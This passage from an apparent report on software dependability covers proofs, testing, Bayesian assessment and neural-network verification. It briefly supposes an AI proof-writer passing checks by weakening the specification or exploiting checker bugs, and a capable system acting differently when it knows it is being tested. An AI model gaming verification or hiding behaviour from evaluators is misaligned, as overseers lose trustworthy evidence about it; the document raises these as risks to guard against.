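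One response is to design the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be as reliable. British nuclear guidance took this approach in the early 1990s by barring assessors from assuming a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. A plant that needs 10⁻⁷ must then get the remaining reduction from separate protection, such as a hard-wired channel. A team can then test the software's share of the requirement in weeks or months.

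A computer that stabilises an aircraft in flight has to keep working. Testing cannot show that it meets a requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and the requirement cannot easily be transferred to a simpler device. Butler and Finelli saw a choice between relaxing such requirements and giving up on experimental proof that they are met, and found neither option "very appealing".

Littlewood and Strigini would decide whether to use a computer by asking what it would replace. If the existing equipment is already safe enough, they are sceptical of replacing it with software that would need ultra-high dependability to match it. If the computer brings new benefits, such as protection against pilot error, they think decision-makers should weigh those benefits against the dependability that can be demonstrated. They want whoever approves such a system to accept the remaining risk openly instead of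 certifying a level of dependability that nobody has demonstrated.

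## What a proof establishes and what stays uncertain

A proof that a flight control program can never fail would establish what 4.6 billion hours of testing could only make likely. Like Hoare's proof of the division program, it would cover every input. But the proof would be about a mathematical description of the program. Relying on it in an aircraft requires that the proof is valid, that the specification describes what people need, and that the description matches the real machine and its surroundings, and people can be wrong about any of these.

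### Errors in the proof

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program proofs lacked what makes mathematical proofs trustworthy. Barwise explains in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that they saw mathematics as a social process in which mathematicians check each other's proofs and reject faulty ones. They thought program proofs were too long, boring and numerous for anyone to do this.

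Machine checking removes much of the difficulty of checking a proof. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. People don't have to read the whole proof, but they still have to trust the checker and the tools around it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports two bugs that could make the tools for one verified system accept incorrect programs. Incompatible software libraries caused one bug, and the other occurred when the operating system sent the tools a signal.

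### Errors in the specification

A valid proof can also establish very little. In the mailing-list message *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) imagines a specification logically equivalent to "true". Every program satisfies it, and the proof takes one step.

Real specifications can have smaller gaps of the same kind. The specification of one system that Fonseca and colleagues studied did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once. If the network duplicated a message, a server could repeat the request and still satisfy the specification. A specification can also contradict itself, so that no system can satisfy it, or require the wrong thing, as the landing-gear rule at Warsaw did.

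### Fetzer and his critics

Even with a valid proof and a good specification, somebody has to connect the mathematics to a physical computer. In a 1988 article, "Program Verification: The Very Idea", the philosopher James Fetzer attacked Hoare's claim that people can in principle deduce everything a program will do from its text. As Barwise summarises the argument, a proof can be conclusive about abstract objects such as algorithms. But a running computer is a physical system, and people can learn how physical systems behave only from experience, which always leaves some uncertainty. So no proof can guarantee what will happen when a machine runs a program.

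Ten researchers, including Nancy Leveson, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in their letter *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989). They accused him of attacking a position that nobody held, since nobody had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. They also pointed to work on verifying compilers, operating systems and computer hardware. Fetzer replied that these are physical systems too. He denied having called verification useless, and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance.

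Other critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, argued that proofs can cover a system down to its logic gates. A physical gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but they thought the difference too small to matter, and that anyone who considered it fatal would have to give up physics too. Barwise largely agrees. He thinks people who verify programs sometimes confuse a model with the thing it models, but models of computers are better than most because engineers built the machines and know how they work.

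These critics defended verification as a way to make accurate predictions, not as a source of certainty. Fetzer did not object to that more modest aim. The remaining question, how likely a given model is to match a given machine, was mainly practical.

### Assumption coverage

Assumption coverage is the probability that the assumptions behind a proof or model hold in the real system. Call it c. If the assumptions hold, the proof makes its claim certain. If one of them fails, the claim may still be true by luck or for some other reason, with a probability q. The overall probability that the claim is true is therefore

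c + (1 − c) × q.

The proof gives no information about q, so an assessor who has only the proof must allow for q = 0, and her confidence in the claim is then only c. If c is 0.999, a flawless proof that a protection system never misses a demand supports that claim with only 99.9 per cent confidence. In the worst case, the system fails whenever an assumption is false, and its probability of failure on the next demand is one in 1,000. Making the proof more rigorous would not help unless it also removed an assumption.

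Small doubts can add up. Suppose the assessor assigns probability 0.0001 to an error in the proof checker, 0.001 to an error in the specification and 0.002 to a mismatch between model and machine. The probability of at least one of these faults is at most 0.0031, however they are related, so c is at least 0.9969. Making a checker error a hundred times less likely would raise this lower bound only to about 0.997, and the assessor would gain much more from a better model of the machine.

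Tests have a similar limit. The 99 per cent confidence that came from 4,602 failure-free demands in an earlier example depended on the tests being realistic and the testers noticing every failure. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that both conditions held, the tests alone support only about 94 per cent confidence. Bishop and colleagues add that doubt about assumptions is usually harder to quantify than doubt from too few tests, and tends to need expert judgement.

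### What happened to verified programs

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Its developers proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the code. In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah reported on three years of compiler testing that included CompCert. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and looked for differences in the results. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers.

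"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports wrong translations in the verified compiler CompCert, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. After the developers fixed these, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more. One bug came from the machine model, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce instructions that the processor could not represent.

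An operating system's kernel controls access to the hardware, so a bug there can affect every other program. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that the seL4 kernel, about 8,700 lines of C, matches its specification. The proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. It exposed 160 bugs in the C code. Testing, early use and automated analysis had found only 16 of them. Klein's team assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of lower-level code were correct.

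These cases are good evidence that proof removes bugs that testing misses, but neither was a search for every way a verified system could fail. Fonseca and colleagues came closer to such a search when they studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. Each had a machine-checked proof that its servers followed a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. Over more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, feeding the servers faulty network messages and files, and checking whether bugs known from other systems occurred in these three.

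| Part of the system | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol | 0 | None |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allows a server to carry out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools accept an incorrect program |
| Unverified code that links the protocol to the network and disk | 11 | The server crashes when a client's request arrives in pieces |

The bugs were in the linking code, specifications and auxiliary tools, which typically came to only a few hundred lines in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. The researchers also looked at known bugs in mature systems without proofs, and found many in the protocols themselves. But the verified systems were research prototypes, and the researchers concentrated on the systems' source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere.

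Eleven of the 16 bugs were the kind that worried Fetzer, in which the real surroundings did not behave as the proof assumed. They were easy to look for once the researchers knew where proofs tend to fail. Their test kit, which ignores the verified code and concentrates on its interfaces, detects 13 of the 16. But the study does not give a value for c. None of the three systems had known protocol bugs, so by the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, an assessor who began with no opinion would give the next such system an 80 per cent chance of doing as well.

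Many developers prove only the design and then write the code by hand. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a 2026 blog post by Antithesis, which sells software testing, describes bugs in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi also uses. The post credits Raft's formal specification with preventing a great many bugs. But the specification covers only the core protocol, and for the rest the code depends on the assumptions of its programmers, whether people or language models.

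AI systems can also write proofs, so verifying software could take much less human effort than it did for seL4. A sound checker accepts only valid steps, whoever wrote them. However, a system that generates thousands of attempts until one passes is more likely than a careful human author to trigger a bug in the checker, such as the two in IronFleet's tools. A system allowed to edit the specification could also pass by weakening it. People would therefore still need to read specifications and test assumptions.

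### The probability of perfection

A program is perfect if it will never fail in a particular operating environment. Littlewood and Rushby prefer this word to "correct" because engineers usually judge correctness against detailed requirements, which may themselves be wrong. A protection system that displays a temperature in the wrong units could still be perfect, as long as it never misses a demand.

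A program is either perfect or not, but nobody can be certain that it is, so an assessor gives its perfection a probability. This combines the view that judges software by correctness with the view that judges dependability by probability. The evidence can include a proof, tests and the simplicity of the design. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, gives the example of a program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs a single bit. Its developers have a good chance of getting it exactly right because it needs only a few lines of code.

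A probability of perfection is most useful for claims about a long period. Suppose one system has a known pfd of 10⁻⁴, and another has a 0.95 probability of perfection and an unknown pfd if it is imperfect.

| Number of demands | Chance of no failure with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ | Chance of no failure with a 0.95 probability of perfection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | At least 95% |
| 100 | 99.0% | At least 95% |
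| 1,000 | 90.5% | At least 95% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | At least 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | At least 95% |

For a single demand, the system with the known pfd has a much better guarantee. After about 513 demands, the possibly perfect system has the better one, because a small risk on each demand accumulates, whereas a perfect program never fails. To be 99 per cent sure of surviving 100 demands, an owner needs a pfd of about 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶ for 10,000 demands. If she is 99 per cent sure that the system is perfect, she can be as sure that it will survive any number of demands.

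A proof does not by itself establish the probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby say assessors should consider how much the proof covers, which might be only an abstract design or might extend to the executable code and even the sensors. They think probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for well-verified simple software, but admit that nobody had experience assessing them. If testers or analysts find a single fault during the final assessment, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the developers have to replace the whole channel.

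### A complex channel with a simple backup

A possibly perfect program can be especially valuable as a backup, like the simple channel in the earlier reactor example. Let p_A be the pfd of the complex channel, A, and p_B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby derive their bound on the whole system's pfd as follows.

1. If A succeeds, the reactor shuts down. If B is perfect, it also shuts down. The system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
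2. On the cautious assumption that an imperfect B always fails when A does, the system's pfd is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, and does not depend on which demand arrives. Once p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on this demand.
4. The probability of both is therefore p_A × p_B.

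If both channels are described by ordinary pfds, the argument fails at step 3, because both channels tend to fail on the same hard demands. An assessor would then need to know how closely the two channels' difficulties match, which is very hard to measure.

The argument also assumes that the channels share almost no mechanism and that the definition of a critical failure is right. It treats p_A and p_B as known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the developers understood the reactor, in which case p_A is 10⁻⁴ and p_B is 10⁻³. If they misunderstood it, p_A is 10⁻² and p_B is 10⁻¹. Multiplying her average values for p_A and p_B gives a system pfd of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying within each case and then averaging the results by her confidence in each gives about 10⁻⁴, which is about eight times as high.

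Littlewood and Rushby use the common-cause probability C from the earlier example to cover this link too. If C is 10⁻⁵, channel A's pfd is 10⁻³ and the assessor is only 99 per cent sure that channel B is perfect (a 10⁻² probability of imperfection), the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Another method, by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, uses confidence levels and does not assume that the beliefs are independent. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, she can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. They describe this as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The 15 per cent doubt is large and, without further evidence, would dominate any estimate of the chance of failure on the next demand.

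The bound can extend to a runtime guard, a simpler, separately assured component that checks or overrides another during operation. Littlewood and Rushby warn that a guard should check the safety of the whole system, because a guard built from a component's own requirements will repeat any mistakes in them. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used the commands of whichever seemed healthier, but a fault stopped that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate monitor could warn of low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. The logic for choosing a computer and the logic for ignoring the monitor relied on the same mistaken assumption about what made a computer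 healthy.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Every estimate of this kind depends on what the assessor believed before the tests. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible range of pfds, and few experts can defend one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs she can justify. The method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic estimate after it is updated with the test results.

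The earlier expert was 99 per cent confident that a pfd was below 0.0005 and said nothing else about it. Before any tests, the worst prior consistent with that statement puts 99 per cent of the probability at a pfd of 0.0005 and the remaining 1 per cent at a pfd of 1. Fifty demands without a failure rule out a pfd of 1. The worst place for the 1 per cent is then a pfd of about 0.02, which is high enough to be dangerous but low enough that the system had a fair chance of passing all 50 tests. This gives the bound of 0.000573 reported earlier.

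*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, November 2025) gives a general solution. The assessor divides the possible values of the probability of failure on demand (pfd) into ranges and states how likely the pfd is to lie in each. For any number of successes and failures in testing, the solution gives the lowest chance of surviving a chosen number of future demands that is consistent with the assessor's probabilities. The prior that produces this lowest chance puts all of each range's probability at a single point.

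They compared this with the usual uniform prior, which treats every probability of failure on demand (pfd) as equally likely. They kept only three probabilities from the uniform prior: that the pfd is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or above 10⁻⁴. The target was about a 99 per cent chance of handling the next 46 demands without failure.

| Failures during the test | Total demands needed with the uniform prior | Total demands needed with the worst prior |
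|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

If no test fails, the cautious assessor needs ten times as many tests as one who uses the uniform prior. Both priors put 99.99 per cent of their probability above 10⁻⁴. The uniform prior spreads most of it over very high pfds, which a few successes rule out, while their formula for the worst prior puts all of it at about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which only a long test can rule out. An assessor who chose the uniform prior for convenience would therefore be relying on a belief about high pfds that she might be unable to defend.

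The table is also relevant to repairs. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and David Wright which found that, after a fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair made no difference than to start counting again from zero.

The method can produce answers that look absurd. Suppose an assessor states only a probability that the software has no faults, and then sees one failure. The lowest chance of future success consistent with her beliefs is now zero, even if she has also seen millions of successes. The failure shows that the software has faults, and her stated belief doesn't exclude a pfd close to 1. Salako and Muhammad defend this result because it shows that her stated beliefs were too weak to support any claim after a failure. To avoid it, she would need evidence that the software is very reliable even if it has faults.

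Tests are also weak evidence of perfection. Suppose an assessor is 50 per cent confident that a system is perfect. If an imperfect version would have a pfd of 10⁻³, passing 5,000 tests raises her confidence to 99.3 per cent. If its pfd would be 10⁻⁶, the same result raises her confidence only to 50.1 per cent, because the imperfect version would almost certainly pass too. Unless she can rule out very small pfds, nearly all of her confidence has to come from proof and the system's simplicity.

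In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues respond by replacing perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a pfd below some limit too small to matter in practice. If the limit is 10⁻⁷, the two-channel bound rises by at most 10⁻⁷. The assessor no longer has to distinguish a perfect program from one that would fail once in a billion demands, but she still cannot tell from 5,000 tests whether a pfd is just above or just below the limit.

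Salako and Muhammad accept that the stated beliefs would strongly influence the result for ultra-high dependability, so an assessor would have to justify those beliefs before the tests could help much.

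## Guarantees for trained neural networks

Nobody can specify which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign in the way Hoare could specify, in one line, what a division program has to do. Developers instead collect thousands of labelled pictures and train a neural network on them, which means adjusting its parameters (often millions of numbers) until its answers mostly match the labels. The labelled pictures take the place of a specification, but they give the right answer only for the pictures in the collection. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2023) quotes a slogan for this, "data is the new specification". According to the paper, engineers can, with difficulty, build ordinary software to ultra-high reliability because they have a specification to work from, but they are unlikely to achieve this with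 trained models.

Developers also expect from the start that the network will make some mistakes on new pictures. Let N(x) be the network's answer to input x and f(x) the right answer. The network's generalisation error is the probability, under the operational profile, that N(x) differs from f(x). Bensalem and colleagues point out that this is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

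A trained network's error can be divided into three parts. Suppose a network misreads 3 per cent of road signs. The best network with the same architecture would misread 1.8 per cent, and the best possible classifier of any kind would misread 0.5 per cent, because some signs are so faded that people disagree about them. Imperfect training then accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the error and the architecture for 1.3. The remaining 0.5 comes from the ambiguity of the task, so training cannot remove it.

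A probability of perfection is little help for trained neural networks, though it was useful for a simple shutdown channel. Bensalem and colleagues observe that people find failures in trained models so easily that no one could call such a model "possibly perfect".

### Three grades of guarantee

Bensalem and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim, from strongest to weakest.

| Guarantee | In symbols | In words |
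|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | N(x) = f(x) for every x in S | The network makes no mistake on any input in the set S |
| Probabilistic | P(N(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε | The chance of a mistake on the next input is at most ε |
| Statistical | P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ | Samples support the bound ε on the error rate with confidence 1 − δ |

The probability in the last row allows for an unlucky sample that makes a bad network look good. If a network reads 4,605 randomly drawn signs without a mistake, the test-length formula gives a statistical guarantee with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01.

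Bensalem and colleagues consider the deterministic guarantee infeasible in practice, mainly because trained models work in open environments, such as city streets, where nobody can list everything they may encounter. They add that there are no practical methods for tight probabilistic guarantees, so they aim for statistical ones. They say a "binary" view of safety, in which engineers find the boundary of safe behaviour and then operate confidently inside it, may suit simple, predictable systems, but they prefer the probabilistic view for complex systems that include AI.

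Whether a deterministic guarantee is feasible depends on S, the set of inputs it must cover. If S contains everything a car's camera might see, the claim that a guarantee is infeasible is hard to dispute. If S contains only small variations on one picture, or the possible states of a simple controller, software tools can often prove the guarantee.

### Proving robustness around one input

Changing a picture too slightly for people to notice can make a network give a different answer. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. Without a full specification, researchers often try to prove a more modest property called local robustness, which means that if the network classifies a particular picture correctly, it gives the same answer for every picture that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel.

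Exact methods turn the network and the property into a set of constraints, and a solver then finds a violation or shows that none exists. Bounded methods pass the whole set of pictures through the network at once and calculate limits on the possible outputs.

Suppose a tiny network has one input x, the brightness of a pixel. It calculates h₁ = 2x and h₂ = 2x − 0.5, replaces any negative result with zero, and outputs "stop sign" if h₁ − h₂ is positive. An engineer wants to prove that it outputs "stop sign" for every x from 0.3 to 0.7.

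1. Over this range, h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and h₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. From these limits alone, h₁ − h₂ could be as low as 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so the proof fails.
3. The engineer splits the range at 0.5. In the lower half, h₁ is at least 0.6 and h₂ at most 0.5. In the upper half, h₁ is at least 1.0 and h₂ at most 0.9.
4. The difference is therefore at least 0.1 in both halves, which completes the proof.

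The first attempt failed because it did not account for h₁ and h₂ rising together. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1, which preserves this relationship. With one such variable e, writing x as 0.5 + 0.2e gives h₁ = 1 + 0.4e and h₂ = 0.5 + 0.4e. The 0.4e terms cancel, so the difference is exactly 0.5 and no splitting is needed.

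In an annual competition, verification tools receive networks, properties and time limits, and must prove each property or find a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine bounds with repeated splitting, as in the example. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled about 94 per cent of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on five of the 24 problem sets.

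| Task of the network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a small drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting flows in a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying small photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifying large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

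Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that bounded methods could handle up to 10,000 hidden neurons, a figure that now looks too low. Verification has also become faster. When researchers first tried to verify the collision-avoidance networks, some properties took days to check, and the checks on others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within the time limit of 116 seconds each.

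However, parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the 18 properties of the largest network concern changes to a single pixel. One set consisted of two vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models. The team that supplied them made them shallow and narrow to ease verification, so they had at most 76,000 parameters. In a set chosen to be hard, the winner settled only 38 of 60 properties.

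Fewer proofs also succeed as the region grows. One of the networks behind the hard set classifies 84 per cent of its test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 per cent are classified correctly even when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 57 and 35 per cent.

Each of these proofs is a deterministic guarantee about one labelled picture. A buyer wants to know how the network will handle new pictures, and for those the 10,000 test pictures support only a statistical claim. The network would be correct and provably robust on about 66 per cent of pictures from the same source, give or take a percentage point. Running the verifier on a new picture could prove that the network gives the same answer for all similar pictures, but not that the answer is correct.

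Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the competition's main track. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers generally do not know the right answers, so a false proof may come to light only if another tool finds a counterexample. A verifier's proof, like any other, also depends on its assumptions. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round numbers, and near the edge of a property the rounding can change the result.

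### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify networks too large for these tools because it only needs to run the network, not analyse its interior. It makes a new classifier, g, from the original network. To classify a picture x, g adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on the result, repeats this many times and returns the most common classification.

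Suppose the network answers "stop sign" on more than half of the noisy copies, and call that share p. The certified radius is the distance within which no change to the picture can alter g's answer. It follows in four steps.

1. An attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it.
2. Only p is known, so the calculation assumes that the "stop sign" answers are arranged in the way that makes their share fall fastest. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this means that they fill everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move.
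3. For that side to contain a share p of the original cloud, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After the move, it is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r from the centre of the cloud.
4. The share of "stop sign" answers is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). It stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is therefore R = σΦ⁻¹(p), which is about 1.16 when σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to this radius could turn one grayscale pixel from black to white. Spread evenly over a photograph with 150,528 values, the same change would alter each value by less than one of the usual 255 brightness steps.

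The statement that no change smaller than R alters g's answer is absolute, but R depends on p, which nobody knows exactly and which has to be estimated from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the test-length formula gives 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 1 − 0.000069, which makes R about 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all giving the same answer. At 99.9 per cent confidence, up to one in every 1,000 certificates could be false on average.

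Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from p alone. They applied the method to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of test pictures. The guarantee applies to g, not to the original network, and using g requires running the network many times for each picture. Even with the guarantee, g can give the same wrong answer for a picture and everything near it.

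### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, such as "stop sign or no entry", and bounds the chance that the set omits the right one. This differs from guaranteeing that an answer is stable. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing the idea in the late 1990s.

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training. Give each a score that is high if the network did badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right label.
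2. Choose a tolerable miss rate, α. Calculate (n + 1)(1 − α), round it up to a whole number k, and let q be the kth smallest score.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score would be at most q.

The set misses the right label only if the new example's true score is above q. If the new example and the n old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, k is 950, so the new score has at most a 50 in 1,000 chance of exceeding q. The set therefore contains the right label with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

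This argument does not require the network to be accurate. An inaccurate network would return large sets, and a set containing every road sign would be useless even though it would always include the correct one.

Exchangeability is the hardest requirement to meet. Independent draws from one fixed operational profile are exchangeable, but consecutive video frames generally are not, and neither are examples collected in summer followed by a new one in winter. Keeping such a guarantee when conditions change requires further methods, which belong in the discussion of systems that learn in use.

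The 95 per cent is also an average. If nine patients in ten are adults, a diagnostic system could cover every adult but only half the children and still reach 95 per cent overall. The figure also averages over possible choices of the 999 examples, so for the set she has drawn, a developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the coverage is at least about 94 per cent.

Conformal prediction therefore offers something close to the tight probabilistic guarantee that Bensalem and colleagues found missing, but for the weaker claim that the right answer is somewhere in a set. As with testing for rare failures, a low miss rate requires many labelled examples. For a miss rate of α, the developer needs at least 1/α − 1 examples. With fewer, the rule has to return every label. A miss rate of one in a billion would take about a billion examples.

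### From local robustness to a probability of failure

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine proofs about single pictures with ordinary tests to estimate a classifier's pfd, the probability of misclassification per random input. The proofs alone do not show how often a classifier will fail in use. Ordinary tests estimate this, but without using what verification has found about the neighbourhood of each test picture.

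The assessor divides the possible inputs into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same label. For each cell, the assessor estimates the chance that the next input falls there and the share of the cell that the network gets wrong. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the product of these two estimates, summed over all cells. The example below groups the cells of an imaginary sign reader by weather.

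| Conditions | Chance that the next input falls here | Share that the network gets wrong | Contribution to the pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| Night | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Snow | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| **Total** | | | **0.0006** |

Snow is rare but accounts for over 80 per cent of the failures. A verifier that checks only whether a cell contains any adversarial example could fail the daylight cells along with the snowy ones, although the network is 5,000 times as likely to be wrong in snow. For this reason, Dong and colleagues prefer to measure the share of each cell that is adversarial. They argue that every practical application has an acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that this share is small, and that requiring no adversarial examples at all is unnecessary and unrealistic.

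A probabilistic guarantee holds if inputs are drawn at random from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs expected in use. It fails if an attacker chooses the inputs, for example by searching for a sticker that makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The owner of a face-recognition lock therefore has good reason to prefer a deterministic guarantee about a small region of inputs, while the owner of a fruit-sorting machine probably does not.

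The estimate also needs a lot of information. The space of possible photographs has far too many cells to examine them all, so an assessor has to work from a sample, and the resulting guarantee is statistical. The assessor also needs a believable operational profile for pictures, which is much harder to obtain than the share of start-up demands at a power station.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

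Despite its name, the proposal allows for uncertainty. The world model can contain probabilities, and the verifier can prove an upper bound on the chance of harm instead of proving that no harm will occur. The proposal can therefore appeal both to people who hold the probabilistic view of dependability and to people who want proofs.

The case for proof rests partly on the weakness of testing. Observing a billion failure-free hours is infeasible, and tests reveal little about situations that nobody thought to include. A capable system might also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. A proof covers every situation that the world model allows, including ones too rare or too dangerous to test. Its assumptions must also be written down, so others can dispute them or watch for signs that they have failed.

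A powerful AI system could design a small controller, a piece of software or a plan, and the verifier would check only that product rather than the network that designed it. Checking the proof does not take great ability, even if finding a good design and its proof does. If AI systems can also help write world models and proofs, the work might take far less than the 20 person-years that went into seL4, the verified operating-system kernel.

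Parts of this already work on a small scale. In the drone problems from the 2026 competition, the world model is a small network trained to imitate the motion of a drone in two dimensions. The specification is stability, meaning that a quantity resembling energy must keep falling, as energy does when a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. The verifier proved this for 68 of the 80 sets of states and found counterexamples in the other 12. Another group of 12 problems asks whether controllers stay safe across their entire range of states, not just near chosen examples. The winner proved safety in six of these and disproved it in the other six. Deterministic guarantees are therefore feasible for systems this simple, at least within the model.

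The main difficulty, also visible in the drone example, is that the proof applies only to a model. The network that imitates the drone may leave out gusts of wind or rotor wear. As with any proof, doubt about the assumptions limits confidence in the result, however small the proved chance of harm. Engineers can reduce that doubt with flight tests. For an AI system that advises governments or designs medicines, the model would have to include people and their bodies, and nobody has a comparable way to check such a model.

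Supporters can reply, much as Fetzer's critics did, that every engineering calculation relies on a model, and that an explicit model is easier to correct than the unstated assumptions behind a test. This is a good reason to build world models, but it does not show that any particular model is accurate enough to support a claim that the probability of harm is very low.

Writing the specification is similarly difficult. "The power line never carries more than its limit" is easy to write as a formula, but "the system does not manipulate its users" is not. A cautious supporter of such guarantees would therefore start with power grids, aircraft and software, where engineers already have usable specifications. That would leave out the general-purpose assistants that prompt much of the concern about AI.

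Verifiers are also far from handling such assistants directly. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) check one layer of a language model at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proved bounds for the attention mechanism in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each result covers small variations on a few sample texts.

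Verifying a language model on every possible text is even harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten tokens. Verification becomes practical only if the inputs follow a pattern that lets the verifier handle them together. This is a strong reason to verify what a language model produces, such as a program, instead of the model itself.

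The hope that AI systems will do much of the work has some early support. Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, was built largely by an AI coding assistant under the direction of two researchers at Stony Brook University over two months. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. But this record is test evidence about the verifier, and a false proof could have gone unnoticed. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs that others can check. The organisers did not yet require tools to supply such proofs, but list this as a longer-term goal.

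## How reliability is stated for language models and agents

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it normally picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next.

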